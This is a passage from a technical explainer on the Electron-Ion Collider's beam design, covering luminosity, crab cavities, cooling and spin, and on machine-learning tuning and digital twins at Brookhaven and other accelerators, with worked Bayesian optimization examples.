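L = 78,300 × 1,160 × (1.75 × 10¹¹) × (6.87 × 10¹⁰) / (4π × 0.0095 × 0.00085)

which is about 1.1 × 10³⁴ per square centimeter per second.

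The formula assumes that the bunches meet head-on and stay equally narrow along their whole length, but a beam spreads out on either side of its focus. The proton bunch's length has a standard deviation of six centimeters, and at that distance from the collision point the proton beam is 30 percent taller than at its focus. Brookhaven and Jefferson Lab multiply by 0.94 to account for this spreading and for the crossing angle, which brings the luminosity down to the advertised 10³⁴. The formula also leaves out the decline in luminosity during a run as the proton beam widens and loses particles. For a four-hour run at these energies, Nagaitsev gives an average of 3 × 10³³, less than a third of the peak.

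Multiplying the first two numbers in the calculation, 78,300 and 1,160, shows that bunches cross about 91 million times a second. If 500,000 collisions a second occur in ePIC, the rate Brookhaven is designing for, only about one crossing in 180 will produce a collision.

A tighter focus would raise the luminosity, but it would also make the beam larger in the first magnets. At a distance l from the collision point, the beta function is β* + l²/β*. The first magnets stand five meters away, where the proton beam is 0.6 millimeters high, about 70 times its height at the focus. Halving β* would make the beam there 40 percent taller, so the magnets would need wider openings and stronger peak fields.

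### Where the gain over HERA comes from

Nagaitsev compares the EIC with HERA as follows. The beam sizes here come from the emittances and β* values in that comparison.

| | HERA | EIC |
|---|---|---|
| Circumference | 6.3 km | 3.8 km |
| Bunches | 174 | 1,160 |
| Charge per proton bunch | 11.7 nC | 11 nC |
| Charge per electron bunch | 5.3 nC | 28 nC |
| Proton beam, width × height (σ) | 99 × 27 µm | 95 × 8.5 µm |
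| Collision energy | 320 GeV | 105 GeV |
| Peak luminosity (per cm² per second) | 5.3 × 10³¹ | 10³⁴ |

Most of the EIC's 190-fold gain in luminosity over HERA comes from more bunches, more electrons per bunch, and a shorter ring, which together account for a factor of about 60. The remaining factor of about 3 comes almost entirely from a flatter beam. The EIC's proton bunches hold slightly less charge than HERA's, and its beam is almost as wide.

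### Meeting at an angle

If the two beams shared one line, each electron bunch would meet a second proton bunch 1.5 meters from the intended collision point, because the bunches in each beam are only about 3 meters apart. The EIC's beams will therefore cross at an angle of 25 milliradians, or 1.4 degrees, which puts them 38 millimeters apart at 1.5 meters from the collision point. The angle also lets each beam have its own focusing magnets close to the detector.

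However, the crossing angle also reduces the overlap between bunches. A proton bunch is hundreds of times longer than it is wide, so two bunches crossing at an angle pass through each other only near the middle. With the EIC's dimensions, this would cut the luminosity by a factor of nearly 6.

Crab cavities recover most of the luminosity lost to the crossing angle. These superconducting cavities push the head of a bunch to one side and its tail to the other, so the bunch travels slightly sideways, like a crab. If the cavities tilt each bunch by half the crossing angle, the bunches line up when they meet. More cavities on the far side of the collision point undo the tilt.

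The push from a crab cavity varies along the bunch as a wave, but ideally it would increase in a straight line from tail to head. The difference hardly matters for the EIC's short electron bunches. But with the main 197-megahertz cavities alone, a proton two standard deviations from the middle of its bunch would be about 60 micrometers out of line, in a beam whose horizontal size (σx) is 95 micrometers. A second set of cavities at twice the frequency straightens the bunch. The design has 12 crab cavities for the ions and two for the electrons, according to Fischer and colleagues.

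Crab cavities have been used with electrons at KEKB, the predecessor of Japan's SuperKEKB, and helped it reach record luminosities. For protons, the evidence is a demonstration at CERN's Super Proton Synchrotron, described in *Dynamic Focusing to Suppress Emittance Transfer in Crab-Crossing Flat Beam Collisions* (2025).

### How the beams disturb each other

Almost all the particles in two crossing bunches miss one another, but each bunch's electric and magnetic fields act like a lens on the other. Particles in a ring oscillate from side to side and up and down around their ideal path, and this lens changes the number of oscillations per lap, called the tune. If the change brings the tune near a simple fraction, errors in the magnets push the particle the same way every few laps until it hits the wall.

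The beam-beam parameter, ξ, measures the size of the change. For the electrons' vertical motion it is

ξ = rₑ·Nₚ·β* / (2π·γ·σy·(σx + σy))

where rₑ is a constant, 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ meters, and γ is the electron's energy divided by its energy at rest, about 19,600 at 10 GeV. The EIC's values give 0.10. Protons are much harder to deflect, and the corresponding figure for them is 0.012.

Physicists can't just add more protons to each bunch, because that would raise ξ for the electrons, and KEKB's record was only 0.12. RHIC's best for protons was 0.015. The EIC has to run close to both limits in the same collisions, which no machine has done. Its designers therefore sought luminosity by using more bunches and flattening the beams. A flat bunch spreads its charge over a wide ribbon, so a particle at its upper edge gets only about half the kick it would get at the edge of a round bunch with the same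 area.

Ion beams, unlike electron beams, are not naturally flat, and nobody has yet collided flat ion beams. *Dynamic Focusing to Suppress Emittance Transfer in Crab-Crossing Flat Beam Collisions* describes a possible problem. In simulations with the EIC's design values, crab crossing and beam-beam forces together made the beam grow vertically, which lowers the luminosity. The paper proposes changing the focusing to counter this, also based on simulations.

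Physicists have tested part of the idea in RHIC. On 23 July 2025, they made a flat ion beam, accelerated it from 31 to 100 GeV per nucleon and stored it for about two hours. The horizontal emittance stayed 11 times the vertical throughout. So an ion beam can stay flat during acceleration and storage, though RHIC had no electron beam to collide it with.

### Cooling the ions

To flatten the ion beam, physicists must reduce its vertical emittance. They call this cooling because it reduces the ions' random motion. In electron cooling, a separate beam of electrons travels alongside the ions at the same speed. The electrons have less random motion than the ions, so the ions lose some of theirs in gentle collisions, much as a hot gas loses heat to a cold one. Physicists in Novosibirsk first demonstrated the technique in 1974.

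The EIC will cool its protons at 24 GeV, just after they enter the ring, using a beam of electrons that travel at the same speed but have an energy of only 12.5 MeV. The two beams will run together for about 170 meters on every lap, and after half an hour the protons' vertical emittance should have fallen by a factor of four to seven. RHIC had a similar cooler from 2019 to 2025, but it was about 20 meters long and its electrons had at most 2 MeV. Brookhaven and Jefferson Lab's design report puts the new cooler in the same later stage as the 41 GeV shortcut, so the storage rings will at first run without the cooler that flattens the proton beam.

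The cooled beam heats up again because protons in the same bunch scatter off one another. At full energy, this widens the beam with a growth time of about two hours. The original plan was to keep cooling the protons during collisions. Electrons would need about 150 MeV to match the speed of 275 GeV protons, and ordinary electron cooling is far too slow at such energies. The 2021 design therefore used an untried method in which the electrons pick up an imprint of the protons' positions, an amplifier strengthens the imprint, and the electrons then give each proton a corrective push.

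The predicted cooling time for this method was good, at about an hour. But the electrons and protons would have to stay in step to within 100 nanometers over 100 meters. Nagaitsev (2025), in *Electron-Ion Collider*, saw "No clear solution yet" for keeping the beams aligned so precisely. High-energy cooling of protons is now a possible upgrade. Heavy ions are easier to cool. RHIC cooled them during collisions by measuring deviations in the beam at one point and correcting them at another, which made collisions between gold nuclei about four times as frequent. The EIC can adapt that system.

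### Preserving the spin

A proton's spin axis rotates as it passes through the bending magnets, about 45 times per lap at 24 GeV and about 525 times at 275 GeV. As the protons accelerate, this rotation repeatedly synchronizes with small sideways fields in the ring, which can then tip the spins over. To counter this, RHIC used Siberian snakes, sets of magnets that turn the spin through 180 degrees so that disturbances on successive laps tend to cancel. Each RHIC ring had two snakes. The EIC's ion ring will have six, with the four extra ones coming from the other RHIC ring and from converted RHIC magnets. *Realizing the Scientific Program with Polarized Ion Beams at EIC* (2025) reports that RHIC reached about 60 percent polarization, which the extra snakes must help raise by another ten percentage points.

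Electrons give off X-rays, called synchrotron radiation, as they go around a bend, and this radiation slowly turns their spins toward one direction. HERA used the effect to polarize its electrons. But the EIC needs bunches of both spin directions at the same time. The radiation would make at least half of them lose polarization, so the injector will replace each bunch before it loses too much. Magnets on either side of the detector turn the spins to point along the beam for the collision and back to vertical afterwards.

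The injector's required speed depends on the electrons' energy. Brookhaven and Jefferson Lab calculate that at 10 GeV, bunches of one spin direction can stay in the ring for more than seven hours and those of the other for about 100 minutes. An injector that delivers one bunch a second could replace all 1,160 in 19 minutes, much faster than necessary. At 18 GeV, the times fall to 10 minutes and less than 4. Even though the ring would then hold only 290 bunches, the injector would have to work at nearly 90 percent of its maximum rate.

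### Starting at 10 GeV

The electron ring was originally to run at up to 18 GeV. Nagaitsev still listed that energy as part of the design in October 2025, but three months later, in *Electron-Ion Collider Design Status*, Nagaitsev (2026) called it a possible upgrade. In May, Marx, Montag and colleagues (2026) still described a ring for 5 to 18 GeV in *Design and Recent Developments of the Electron Storage Ring*. By July 2026 the stated range was 5 to 10 GeV, "upgradeable to 18".

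Money is probably the main reason for waiting. Jefferson Lab's *EIC at JLab Monthly Newsletter Summer Edition 2025* (2025) describes the division into subprojects as a way to make the most technical progress with limited funding. The equipment for 18 GeV is easy to separate from the rest. An electron's energy loss to synchrotron radiation rises with the fourth power of its energy, from 3.7 MeV per lap at 10 GeV to about 40 MeV at 18 GeV. At 18 GeV, the cavities that replace this energy would have to supply 56 million volts per lap instead of 22.5 million.

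Radiated power would also limit the benefit of upgrading to 18 GeV. At the full current of 2.5 amperes, the beam would radiate about 100 megawatts, but the project has set a limit of 10 megawatts to control its electricity bill. The current would therefore have to fall to 0.23 amperes, which would reduce the luminosity to about 1.5 × 10³³. The collision energy would rise from 105 to 141 GeV, allowing physicists to reach values of x 1.8 times lower at the same Q² and y. This matters most in the search for gluon saturation. For measurements limited by the number of collisions, an electron energy of 10 GeV is better.

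### Why the machine will be hard to tune

Most of the numbers above are design values. To reach them, operators will have to find the right combination of the EIC's tens of thousands of settings. The rapid-cycling synchrotron alone has about 1,300 main magnets, though many share a power supply.

The settings affect one another. When operators change the proton energy, they must also shift the orbit, which takes the protons through a different part of every magnet and so changes their focusing. Adding protons changes the electrons' tune. The electron beam would naturally be too flat to match the proton beam, so operators will make it taller with small vertical detours in its orbit, but these also tend to tilt the electrons' spins.

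Small errors matter because a beam is only 8.5 micrometers high, about a tenth of the width of a human hair. If the two beams miss each other vertically by that distance, the luminosity falls by 22 percent. Models can supply good starting values, but they describe a machine with fewer faults than the real one. *A Collimation System Baseline Design for the Electron Storage Ring* (Natochii, Aschenauer and colleagues, 2026) presents a design for the blocks that catch stray electrons before they reach the detector. The team's simulations did not yet include errors in the beam's orbit and focusing, although the team expects these to have the largest direct effect on how well the blocks work.

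Operators cannot try every combination of settings. Twenty settings with ten possible values each have 10²⁰ combinations, and testing one per second would take more than 200 times the age of the universe. Operators usually adjust a few settings at a time, but adjusting the second can change the best value for the first. The beams also change during tuning. Over an hour, the protons spread out and grow fewer. A new electron bunch with a slightly different charge arrives every second, and magnets and electronics drift with temperature.

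## Tuning the beams by machine learning

Accelerator physicists often handle this kind of problem with Bayesian optimization, a search that builds a statistical model of the results so far and uses it to choose the next setting to try. It suits machines where every trial takes time and nobody has a formula for the outcome. At Brookhaven, physicists have used it on an ion source, on the beam lines between the pre-accelerators and on RHIC itself, adjusting two to 19 settings at a time.

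### Choosing the next trial

The statistical model is usually a Gaussian process. For every combination of settings, including those nobody has tried, it gives a bell curve of possible results. The center of the curve is the prediction and its width is the uncertainty. A function called the kernel determines how much a measurement at one setting affects the prediction at another. Gu, Coe and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Optimization of The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider Luminosity via s\* Control*, used a common kernel for their experiments at Brookhaven:

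k(x, x′) = a² exp(−Σᵢ (xᵢ − xᵢ′)² / 2ℓᵢ²)

Here x and x′ are two combinations of settings, and xᵢ is the value of setting i. The kernel is large when the combinations are close together, which expresses the assumption that similar settings give similar results. The number a is the typical size of the variation in the results. Each ℓᵢ is a length scale, roughly how far operators must move setting i before the result changes much. The program can estimate a and the length scales by finding the values that make the measurements so far most probable.

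The prediction m and uncertainty u at an untried combination are then

m = kᵀK⁻¹y

u² = a² − kᵀK⁻¹k

where y is the list of results so far, as differences from the average. K is the table of kernel values between every pair of measured settings, and k is the list of kernel values between the measured settings and the new one. The first formula is a weighted sum of the earlier results, in which nearby settings usually count most. The second starts with the full variance, a², and subtracts what the measurements have already revealed.

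The program still has to decide where to measure next. Gu and colleagues used a rule called expected improvement, which is the average amount by which a trial would beat the best result so far, counting any worse result as zero:

EI = (m − y_best)·Φ(z) + u·φ(z), where z = (m − y_best)/u

Φ(z) is the probability that a value drawn from a standard bell curve is below z, and φ(z) is the curve's height at z. The first term favors settings predicted to perform well, and the second favors settings where the prediction is uncertain.

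Suppose operators are adjusting one magnet. At 0 amperes they measured a beam 4 percent weaker than average, and at 2 amperes a beam 6 percent stronger. Let a be 10 percent and ℓ be 1 ampere. To judge a trial at 3 amperes, the program first calculates the kernel values, here divided by a². They are exp(−3²/2) = 0.011 between the new setting and the first measurement, exp(−1²/2) = 0.607 between the new setting and the second, and exp(−2²/2) = 0.135 between the two measurements. Applying K⁻¹ gives weights of −0.072 for the first result and 0.616 for the second, so

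m = −0.072 × (−4) + 0.616 × 6 = 4.0

u² = 100 × (1 + 0.072 × 0.011 − 0.616 × 0.607) = 62.7, so u = 7.9

The best result so far is 6, which makes z = (4.0 − 6)/7.9 = −0.25. For that z, Φ is 0.40 and φ is 0.387, and the expected improvement is −2.0 × 0.40 + 7.9 × 0.387, or about 2.3 percent. The same calculation for other settings gives:

| Magnet current | Prediction m | Uncertainty u | Expected improvement |
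|---|---|---|---|
| 1 A | +1.1% | 5.9% | 0.7% |
| 2.5 A | +5.7% | 4.6% | 1.7% |
| 3 A | +4.0% | 7.9% | 2.3% |
| 4 A | +0.9% | 9.9% | 1.9% |

Of these four, the program would try 3 amperes, although it predicts a stronger beam at 2.5. A search that followed the prediction alone would stay close to 2 amperes and might miss a much better setting. After the trial, the program adds the new result to y and repeats the calculation with three measurements.

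Real readings are noisy. The usual remedy is to add the noise variance to the diagonal of K, so the model no longer has to pass exactly through every reading. Noise can also distort the rule, because one lucky reading may become the "best result so far". Most experiments therefore average several readings in each trial.

### Brookhaven's ion source

In 2023 Gu and colleagues tested the method at the Electron Beam Ion Source, which supplies heavy ions to Brookhaven's accelerators. They used GPTune, a program that Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory originally wrote to tune software on supercomputers. GPTune controlled the power supplies that steer and focus silicon ions entering and leaving the source.

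Each trial took about 46 seconds. The power supplies needed up to 14 seconds to settle, and the program then averaged four readings taken eight seconds apart. A single reading varied by about 10 percent even when nobody changed anything.

The team began with the line that carries ions out of the source. GPTune adjusted ten settings over 70 trials, which took a little under an hour, and the beam intensity rose by 43 percent. It then adjusted nine settings on the line into the source over 60 trials, and the intensity rose by a further 22 percent. The source also drifted during the tests, and in a simple before-and-after comparison that drift could have looked like improvement, so the team checked the total by switching between the old and new settings and measuring the beam each time. With both lines tuned, the beam was 68 to 71 percent more intense than with the default settings.

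GPTune then adjusted all 19 settings together and gained another 7.1 percent in 90 trials. Gu and colleagues suggest that the gain was smaller because the earlier runs had already found good settings and because losses further down the line may have limited the reading. The run therefore shows that the search still works with 19 settings, but gives little evidence of how well it would do from a bad start.

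The main benefit of GPTune was saving time. According to Gu and colleagues, an experienced operator could reach a similar intensity by hand in one to two weeks, while each stage took GPTune only a few hours of beam time. Nobody tested the two side by side, and the 70 percent figure depends on how poor the default settings were.

### Moving the narrowest point of RHIC's beam

A collider is harder to tune than an ion source because its beam deteriorates during the search. In autumn 2025, Gu and colleagues used GPTune at RHIC to adjust the position of the beam's narrowest point, or waist, which the operators had never tuned separately. If the waist is too far upstream or downstream of the collision point, the beam is wider where it meets the other beam and fewer particles collide.

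A beam has one waist for its width and another for its height. GPTune moved both waists of one of RHIC's two beams by changing the currents in focusing magnets on either side of the collision point. A separate calculation set the proportions of these changes to disturb the rest of the focusing as little as possible. Before the beams collided, the team measured the waists and found them 10 to 20 centimeters from the requested positions, possibly because the magnets had retained some of their earlier magnetization.

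The program measured success by the rate of neutral particles leaving the collisions almost parallel to the beam. The team divided this rate by the product of the two beam currents because the beams lose particles over time, which would otherwise make each setting look worse than the one before it. The correction is incomplete because the beams also grow wider with time.

On 15 October the team deliberately moved the waists half a meter from their normal positions, one in each direction. GPTune improved the collision rate on its first trial and then repeatedly found good positions.

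On 5 November the team tested whether GPTune could beat the normal positions. They returned the waists to normal at intervals, every 60 seconds in one part of the test, and fitted a falling curve to those readings to estimate the rate the normal positions would give at any moment. Of the 15 combinations GPTune tried, only two gave a higher rate than the curve, and the better one was higher by 0.036 kilohertz, less than the noise level of 0.078 kilohertz. Gu and colleagues calculated that noise level from the scatter of the 15 results, so it includes any real differences between the settings and may be too high. But choosing the best of 15 favors lucky readings, and the other 13 were at or below the curve. The test confirmed that the normal positions were about as good as any GPTune could find.

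Gu and colleagues make a convincing case that the measurement was more to blame than the algorithm. The equipment that was supposed to shorten RHIC's bunches was not running, so the bunches had a standard deviation of 0.9 to 1.2 meters instead of the intended 0.2. Long bunches collide over a long stretch of beam pipe. Moving the waist by 20 centimeters improves the focus at one end of this stretch and worsens it at the other, and the particle counter adds up collisions along the whole stretch. The innermost part of sPHENIX detects collisions only in the central 20 centimeters and would have responded more strongly, but its signal reached the control room several minutes late.

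At the EIC, the proton bunches will have a standard deviation of 6 to 7.5 centimeters and the electron bunches less than one, so nearly all collisions will happen close to one point. The protons' vertical focus is also very tight, with a β* of 0.072 meters. If the vertical waist were 10 centimeters out of place, the formula β* + l²/β* gives a beta function of 0.21 meters at the collision point, and the proton beam there would be 1.7 times too tall. A 20-centimeter error would make it three times too tall. With the electron beam unchanged, the luminosity would fall by about 30 percent in the first case and 55 percent in the second. A search could therefore easily detect errors as large as RHIC's, and they would be worth correcting. The horizontal waist matters much less, because the horizontal β* is 0.80 meters and a 20-centimeter error would widen the beam by only 3 percent.

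### Matching the operators

Brookhaven National Laboratory says that algorithms maintain beam quality about as well as expert operators. That statement is probably based on EIC-BeamAI's work on two transfer lines, one carrying protons from the linear accelerator to the Booster and the other from the Booster to the Alternating Gradient Synchrotron (AGS).

The first line has 13 focusing magnets and 16 steering magnets. *Machine Learning Applications for Improving Accelerator Operations for the EIC* (Lin, 2025) describes a test in which Bayesian optimization controlled two of each, all near the end of the line. Operators routinely scrape off the outer part of the beam in the Booster to make it narrow enough for RHIC. The program therefore maximized the number of protons left after scraping, which depends on the beam's density as well as its total number of protons. As the intensity rose, the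 beam further down the chain became smaller horizontally and vertically.

The second line is harder to tune because the effects of its 15 focusing magnets and six steering magnets overlap, so operators cannot steer the beam without also changing its shape, as Lin, Kasparian and colleagues explain in *AI-Ready Lattice Representation and ML Optimization*. In one test, according to Lin, the team deliberately mis-set four steering magnets and let the program recover the beam. Within 130 trials it had matched the earlier best intensity and brightness (the number of particles relative to the emittance), with different magnet settings. In *Application of Bayesian optimization to BtA injection at BNL*, Hamwi, Burkhart and colleagues (2025) used up to four steering magnets and three focusing magnets, which they chose by calculating where along the line each would be most useful. They also recovered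 a high intensity from a poor starting point, without widening the beam.

These tests support the claim "comparable to operators" only in a limited sense. After someone had set a handful of magnets wrong, the program adjusted them and matched settings that people had found earlier. In a more impressive result, the program started from the settings then in use and increased the share of the beam that passed from the Booster to the AGS by 20 percent. Hoffstaetter says it can keep the AGS injection optimized without human intervention. Operators can now run such searches from the control room through a program called Badger, which Brookhaven staff had to adapt to the laboratory's control system.

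The emittance measurements are a weakness in this evidence. In *ML Applications and Experiences at BNL hadron injector complex*, Lin (2026) calls the readings from the AGS's beam-profile monitor unreliable and reports that the transfer line has no working position monitors. The claim of equal brightness is therefore less certain than the claim of equal intensity. Brookhaven is preparing a new profile monitor that should have less noise, and EIC-BeamAI is training models to interpret the old monitor's signals and flag abnormal readings. Lin concludes that the instruments limit the work more than the algorithms do.

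Even with perfect instruments, it would be hard to tell whether operators or algorithms had found the best settings. *Machine learning applications for improving accelerator operations at the hadron injector complex* (Lin, Brown and colleagues, 2026) points out that RHIC's operators became very skilled over decades and that no single number shows whether a machine is at its overall best. *Bayesian Optimization of the Beam Injection Process into a Storage Ring* (Xu, Boltz and colleagues, 2022) reports a direct comparison at the Karlsruhe Research Accelerator in Germany, where the method tuned up to nine settings and beat both manual tuning and Nelder-Mead, an older search algorithm. Staff there now use Bayesian optimization regularly, and it helped them restart the machine after installing new injection magnets.

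Electron cooling works only if the electron and ion beams overlap closely. Lin reports that physicists at Brookhaven used Bayesian optimization to align the electrons with the ions in RHIC's low-energy cooler, judging each trial by how fast the ion beam shrank. After 40 starting measurements, the program came close to the best alignment in three steps. The EIC's much longer cooler will need the same kind of alignment.

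At a separate cooling experiment, physicists needed to find the settings of two magnets that would focus an electron beam vertically. The usual scan covered 117 combinations, with 13 settings for one magnet and nine for the other, and took over an hour. They trained a neural network on the first 54 combinations and used it to choose only seven more to measure. This halved the time and produced results that Lin calls satisfactory but preliminary.

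### Polarization

EIC-BeamAI's first grant from the Department of Energy, covering 2023 to 2025, funded work to raise RHIC's polarization. Most of the loss in the pre-accelerators happens in the AGS, where polarization falls from 80–84 percent at entry to 67–70 percent at the end of acceleration. But polarization is hard to tune directly because each measurement is slow and has a large error. A search that needs 100 trials would either take far too long or rely on readings too rough to distinguish good settings from bad ones.

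Between 1983 and 1988, physicists at the AGS tuned a polarized proton beam by hand to get it past 45 energies at which the spins tend to tip over. *Realizing the Scientific Program with Polarized Ion Beams at EIC* describes how they corrected the fields with 95 small steering magnets and ten fast-pulsed focusing magnets, measured the polarization, and adjusted again. They ended with about 42 percent polarization. According to the paper, machine learning should make such work much faster at the EIC, including in the electron synchrotron, where many weak disturbances of the spins may appear.

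EIC-BeamAI has mostly tried to improve polarization indirectly, by reducing the beam's emittance. Protons in a wider beam pass through stronger disturbing fields and lose more polarization, so a smaller emittance should protect their spins. Putting more protons in each bunch raises the emittance and lowers the polarization, which is why the team tries to improve brightness as well as intensity. The polarization did appear to rise when the program tuned the line into the Booster, but Lin warns that the limits of the instruments are significant. The purpose of the first grant was to improve polarization, but the evidence for that improvement remains much weaker than the evidence for higher intensity.

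### Merging bunches by reinforcement learning

Another way to protect polarization is to split each bunch in the Booster and merge the pieces later in the AGS. Protons repel one another, and spreading them over smaller bunches weakens the repulsion during acceleration. In *Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Bunch Merge in the AGS*, Gao, Sukhanov and colleagues (2026) report that physicists have already tested parts of this procedure and propose it for the EIC.

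Merging is delicate because operators have to coordinate the voltages and timing of several sets of radio-frequency cavities as the bunches come together, and the best settings change over time. With the wrong settings, the new bunch may be too long, wobble, or leave some protons behind in small stray bunches.

For this task the team used reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent tries actions, receives a score for each result, and learns a rule for choosing good actions. An agent needs thousands of practice attempts but can then respond almost at once, whereas Bayesian optimization needs no training but has to search again whenever conditions change. The team trained their agent in a simulation, with 10,000 initial examples and 4,000 training steps, and scored it on how little the emittance grew.

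The researchers then tested the agent on the real AGS. They spoiled the merge by turning the cavity voltages down nearly to zero partway through, and the agent had to restore it. According to Hoffstaetter, it found good settings after one step, with results comparable to the normal ones. So a rule learned in simulation worked on the machine, at least for this fault. As with the transfer lines, the agent restored a known level of performance but did not exceed it.

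The collaboration is also developing a version in which a large language model guides the agent's training. Zhao, Brown and colleagues describe it in *Active Supervision for AGS Bunch-Merging with LLM-Based Reinforcement Learning*. According to Hoffstaetter, this version learns faster and performs better. Another agent, for steering protons into the AGS, learns to increase the share of the beam that survives. *RL control for AGS Injection in silico* (2026) describes how that agent works in a simulation that can also show where around the ring protons are lost.

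### Searching without losing the beam

A bad trial wastes a few seconds of beam in the pre-accelerators, but in a storage ring it can send particles into the pipe wall or the detector and force the protection system to dump the whole beam. Once the EIC's cooler is installed, replacing a dumped proton beam would take at least half an hour for cooling, plus the time to refill the ring and accelerate again. Physicists at SuperKEKB, the electron-positron collider in Japan, have tested a search method that reduces this risk.

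SuperKEKB tops up its beams continuously, and its operators often have to readjust the injection several times a day so that the ring captures as much of each new bunch as possible. No simulation reproduces the injection system accurately, good settings become outdated within hours, and the readings are so noisy that an older search algorithm often failed. In *Implementation and Deployment of an Injection Tuning Tool Using Bayesian Optimization*, Kato and Mitsuka (2026) adjusted the height at which the new beam enters and its vertical and horizontal angles.

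The team kept the search inside a small region around the current settings because operators know from experience that the beam does not suddenly fail there. The program took 10 starting measurements and then made 30 trials, which together lasted about half an hour. If it found better settings, the team centered a new small region on them and began again. This let the search cover a long distance in small steps, but it may settle on a local peak and miss a higher one outside the region.

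The program also changed the magnets gradually, by at most 0.0015 millimeters or milliradians at a step, so that the power supplies could keep up. Long moves therefore took longer, and to discourage them Kato and Mitsuka multiplied the score of each candidate by

exp(−½ Σᵢ wᵢ²(xᵢ − x₀ᵢ)²)

where x₀ is the current setting and the weights w control how strongly the program prefers to stay nearby. A distant setting now needs a much higher expected improvement to win. This shortened each search by two to five minutes with no visible loss in performance.

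The team tested the tool on 12 days in November and December 2024, while the collider was taking physics data. The tool never triggered a beam dump. On six of the days, the share of the beam captured rose by more than the team thought drift could explain. Their threshold was strict, at 7.9 percent for positrons and 10 percent for electrons, so some of the smaller gains may have been real. On 25 December the captured share of the positron beam rose from 54.5 to 68.4 percent. This allowed the operators to store more positron current than ever before and helped the collider set a world record for luminosity.

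The most important of the three settings changed from day to day, which is a good reason to repeat the search rather than save one ideal solution. But Kato and Mitsuka used only three settings, and chose them partly because they carried a relatively low risk of damaging equipment. A search over more settings can go wrong in more ways, and operators may not know where its safe region ends.

### Thousands of settings

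The EIC will have tens of thousands of settings, while Brookhaven's largest Bayesian search covered 19. At the ion source, GPTune needed about five to seven trials per setting. At that ratio, tuning 10,000 settings with five 46-second trials each would take nearly four weeks, and the machine would drift long before the search ended. The ratio would probably rise, because each added setting enlarges the space the model has to learn.

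Operators will therefore have to apply these methods to small groups of settings, as they do when tuning by hand. The groups should affect each other as little as possible, and calculations like those of Hamwi and colleagues can help to choose them. A digital twin, a computer model updated with live measurements from the machine, could shorten each search by supplying good starting points.

Drift is easier to handle. Gu and colleagues suggest building the change over time into the model, or giving it the known formula for luminosity so that it has less to learn from the readings. The model can account for time by treating it as an extra input to the kernel, which gives older measurements less weight. Both approaches should help at the EIC, whose beams will also change during tuning.

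EIC-BeamAI depends on federal grants separate from the collider's own budget. Hoffstaetter says that AI is not part of the EIC construction project, partly because its use in running accelerators is so new. The current grants end in 2027, years before the EIC will have a beam.

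## Virtual copies of the accelerator and protection against faults

A digital twin could help protect the accelerator as well as give a tuning search a good starting point. In Brookhaven's May article, Hoffstaetter suggests that a twin could detect a magnet behaving oddly and prompt a shutdown before the machine is at risk. Physicists have since used a twin to help find an odd magnet in the Booster, but the analysis was slow and the magnet posed no known danger. The measured evidence on catching faults quickly comes from other laboratories.

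### How a twin is built

*Closing the Loop* (Brynes, King and colleagues, 2026) describes a digital twin built for several British accelerators. One set of files lists every magnet and cavity, with its physical properties and its name in the control system. The twin reads the machine's current settings, converts magnet currents into field strengths and passes them to a simulation of the beam. The results appear as readings on virtual instruments, which physicists can compare with the real ones. At CLARA, a test accelerator at Daresbury, the twin reproduced how bunch length changed as physicists adjusted the compression, but not the exact lengths. Each update took a few seconds, even with only 4,096 simulated particles.

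Strictly speaking, a model is a digital twin only if its results automatically adjust the machine. If data flow only from the machine to the model, Brynes and colleagues prefer the term "digital shadow", and a person decides whether to act on the results. They want every laboratory to check its model against beam measurements before letting the model control hardware.

The files contain design values, and real magnets differ from them. Lin, Sagan and colleagues (2024) investigated two likely causes of mismatch in Brookhaven's Booster: magnets slightly out of position, and magnets whose field is stronger or weaker than expected for a given current. Physicists can look for such errors by deflecting the beam with a small steering magnet and measuring how far it moves elsewhere in the ring. That distance depends on the quadrupoles, which focus the beam.

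Suppose the model predicts a shift of 10.0 millimeters at one position monitor, and each percent of missing strength in one quadrupole would add 0.15 millimeters to the shift. Before the measurement, physicists assume this quadrupole has its nominal strength, give or take 3 percent. Each monitor reading has an error of 0.15 millimeters. A shift is the difference between two readings, so its error is 0.15 × √2, or 0.21 millimeters.

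If the measured shift is 10.6 millimeters, that result alone implies a quadrupole 0.6/0.15 = 4 percent too weak, with an uncertainty of 0.21/0.15 = 1.4 percent. Bayes' theorem combines this with the initial assumption, weighting each by one over its uncertainty squared:

weakness = (0/3² + 4/1.4²) / (1/3² + 1/1.4²) = 3.3 percent

uncertainty = 1/√(1/3² + 1/1.4²) = 1.3 percent

In the twin, the quadrupole now has 96.7 percent of its nominal strength, a shortfall of 3.3 percent. A second measurement with the same result would change the estimated shortfall to 3.6 percent, with an uncertainty of 0.9 percentage points.

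However, physicists cannot separate the errors of two magnets with one monitor. If a neighboring quadrupole had the same effect on the shift, the reading would give only the sum of the two errors. They therefore use many steering magnets and monitors and fit the errors of all the quadrupoles at once.

### The Booster's weak magnet

Kelly, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning assisted Bayesian calibration of an accelerator digital twin*, did this for the Booster's 48 quadrupoles. A script set each steering magnet in turn to 22 amperes in one direction, to zero and to 22 amperes in the other, usually three times each, which gave 337 measurements. Hardware failures and lack of space left 15 usable horizontal monitors and 18 vertical ones, instead of 24 of each. The existing model's predictions were mostly within a millimeter of the measured shifts, but the differences were much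 larger than the measurement errors.

The fit has to try thousands of combinations of strengths, and it requires derivatives, which describe how the predicted orbit responds to a small change in each strength. Bmad, the simulation program, cannot supply them, so the team trained neural networks to imitate it, using about 820,000 simulated orbits for the horizontal direction and 870,000 for the vertical. The networks' typical errors were 0.057 and 0.017 millimeters, well below the monitors' typical error of 0.15 millimeters.

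Most quadrupoles were within 2.5 percent of their nominal strength. One, called D8, was 4.2 percent too weak, with a 95 percent uncertainty of 2 percentage points. Its estimated strength stayed below nominal when the team used different data selections and initial assumptions. They don't yet know why it is weak. Putting the fitted strengths into Bmad roughly halved the model's horizontal errors and reduced its vertical errors by less.

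That improvement is probably somewhat overstated, because Kelly and colleagues measured it on the same kind of data they had used for the fit. With 48 adjustable strengths, a fit will reduce some of the mismatch even if it assigns the errors to the wrong magnets. A better test would be to predict orbits from a later day or another point in the Booster's cycle, since all the data came from 92 milliseconds into the cycle.

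Hoffstaetter has also said that these systems learn how magnets are misaligned. The Booster fit, however, estimated the magnets' strengths, not their positions. An off-center quadrupole gives the beam a constant push, which largely cancels when physicists subtract one orbit from another.

### What physics adds to a statistical model

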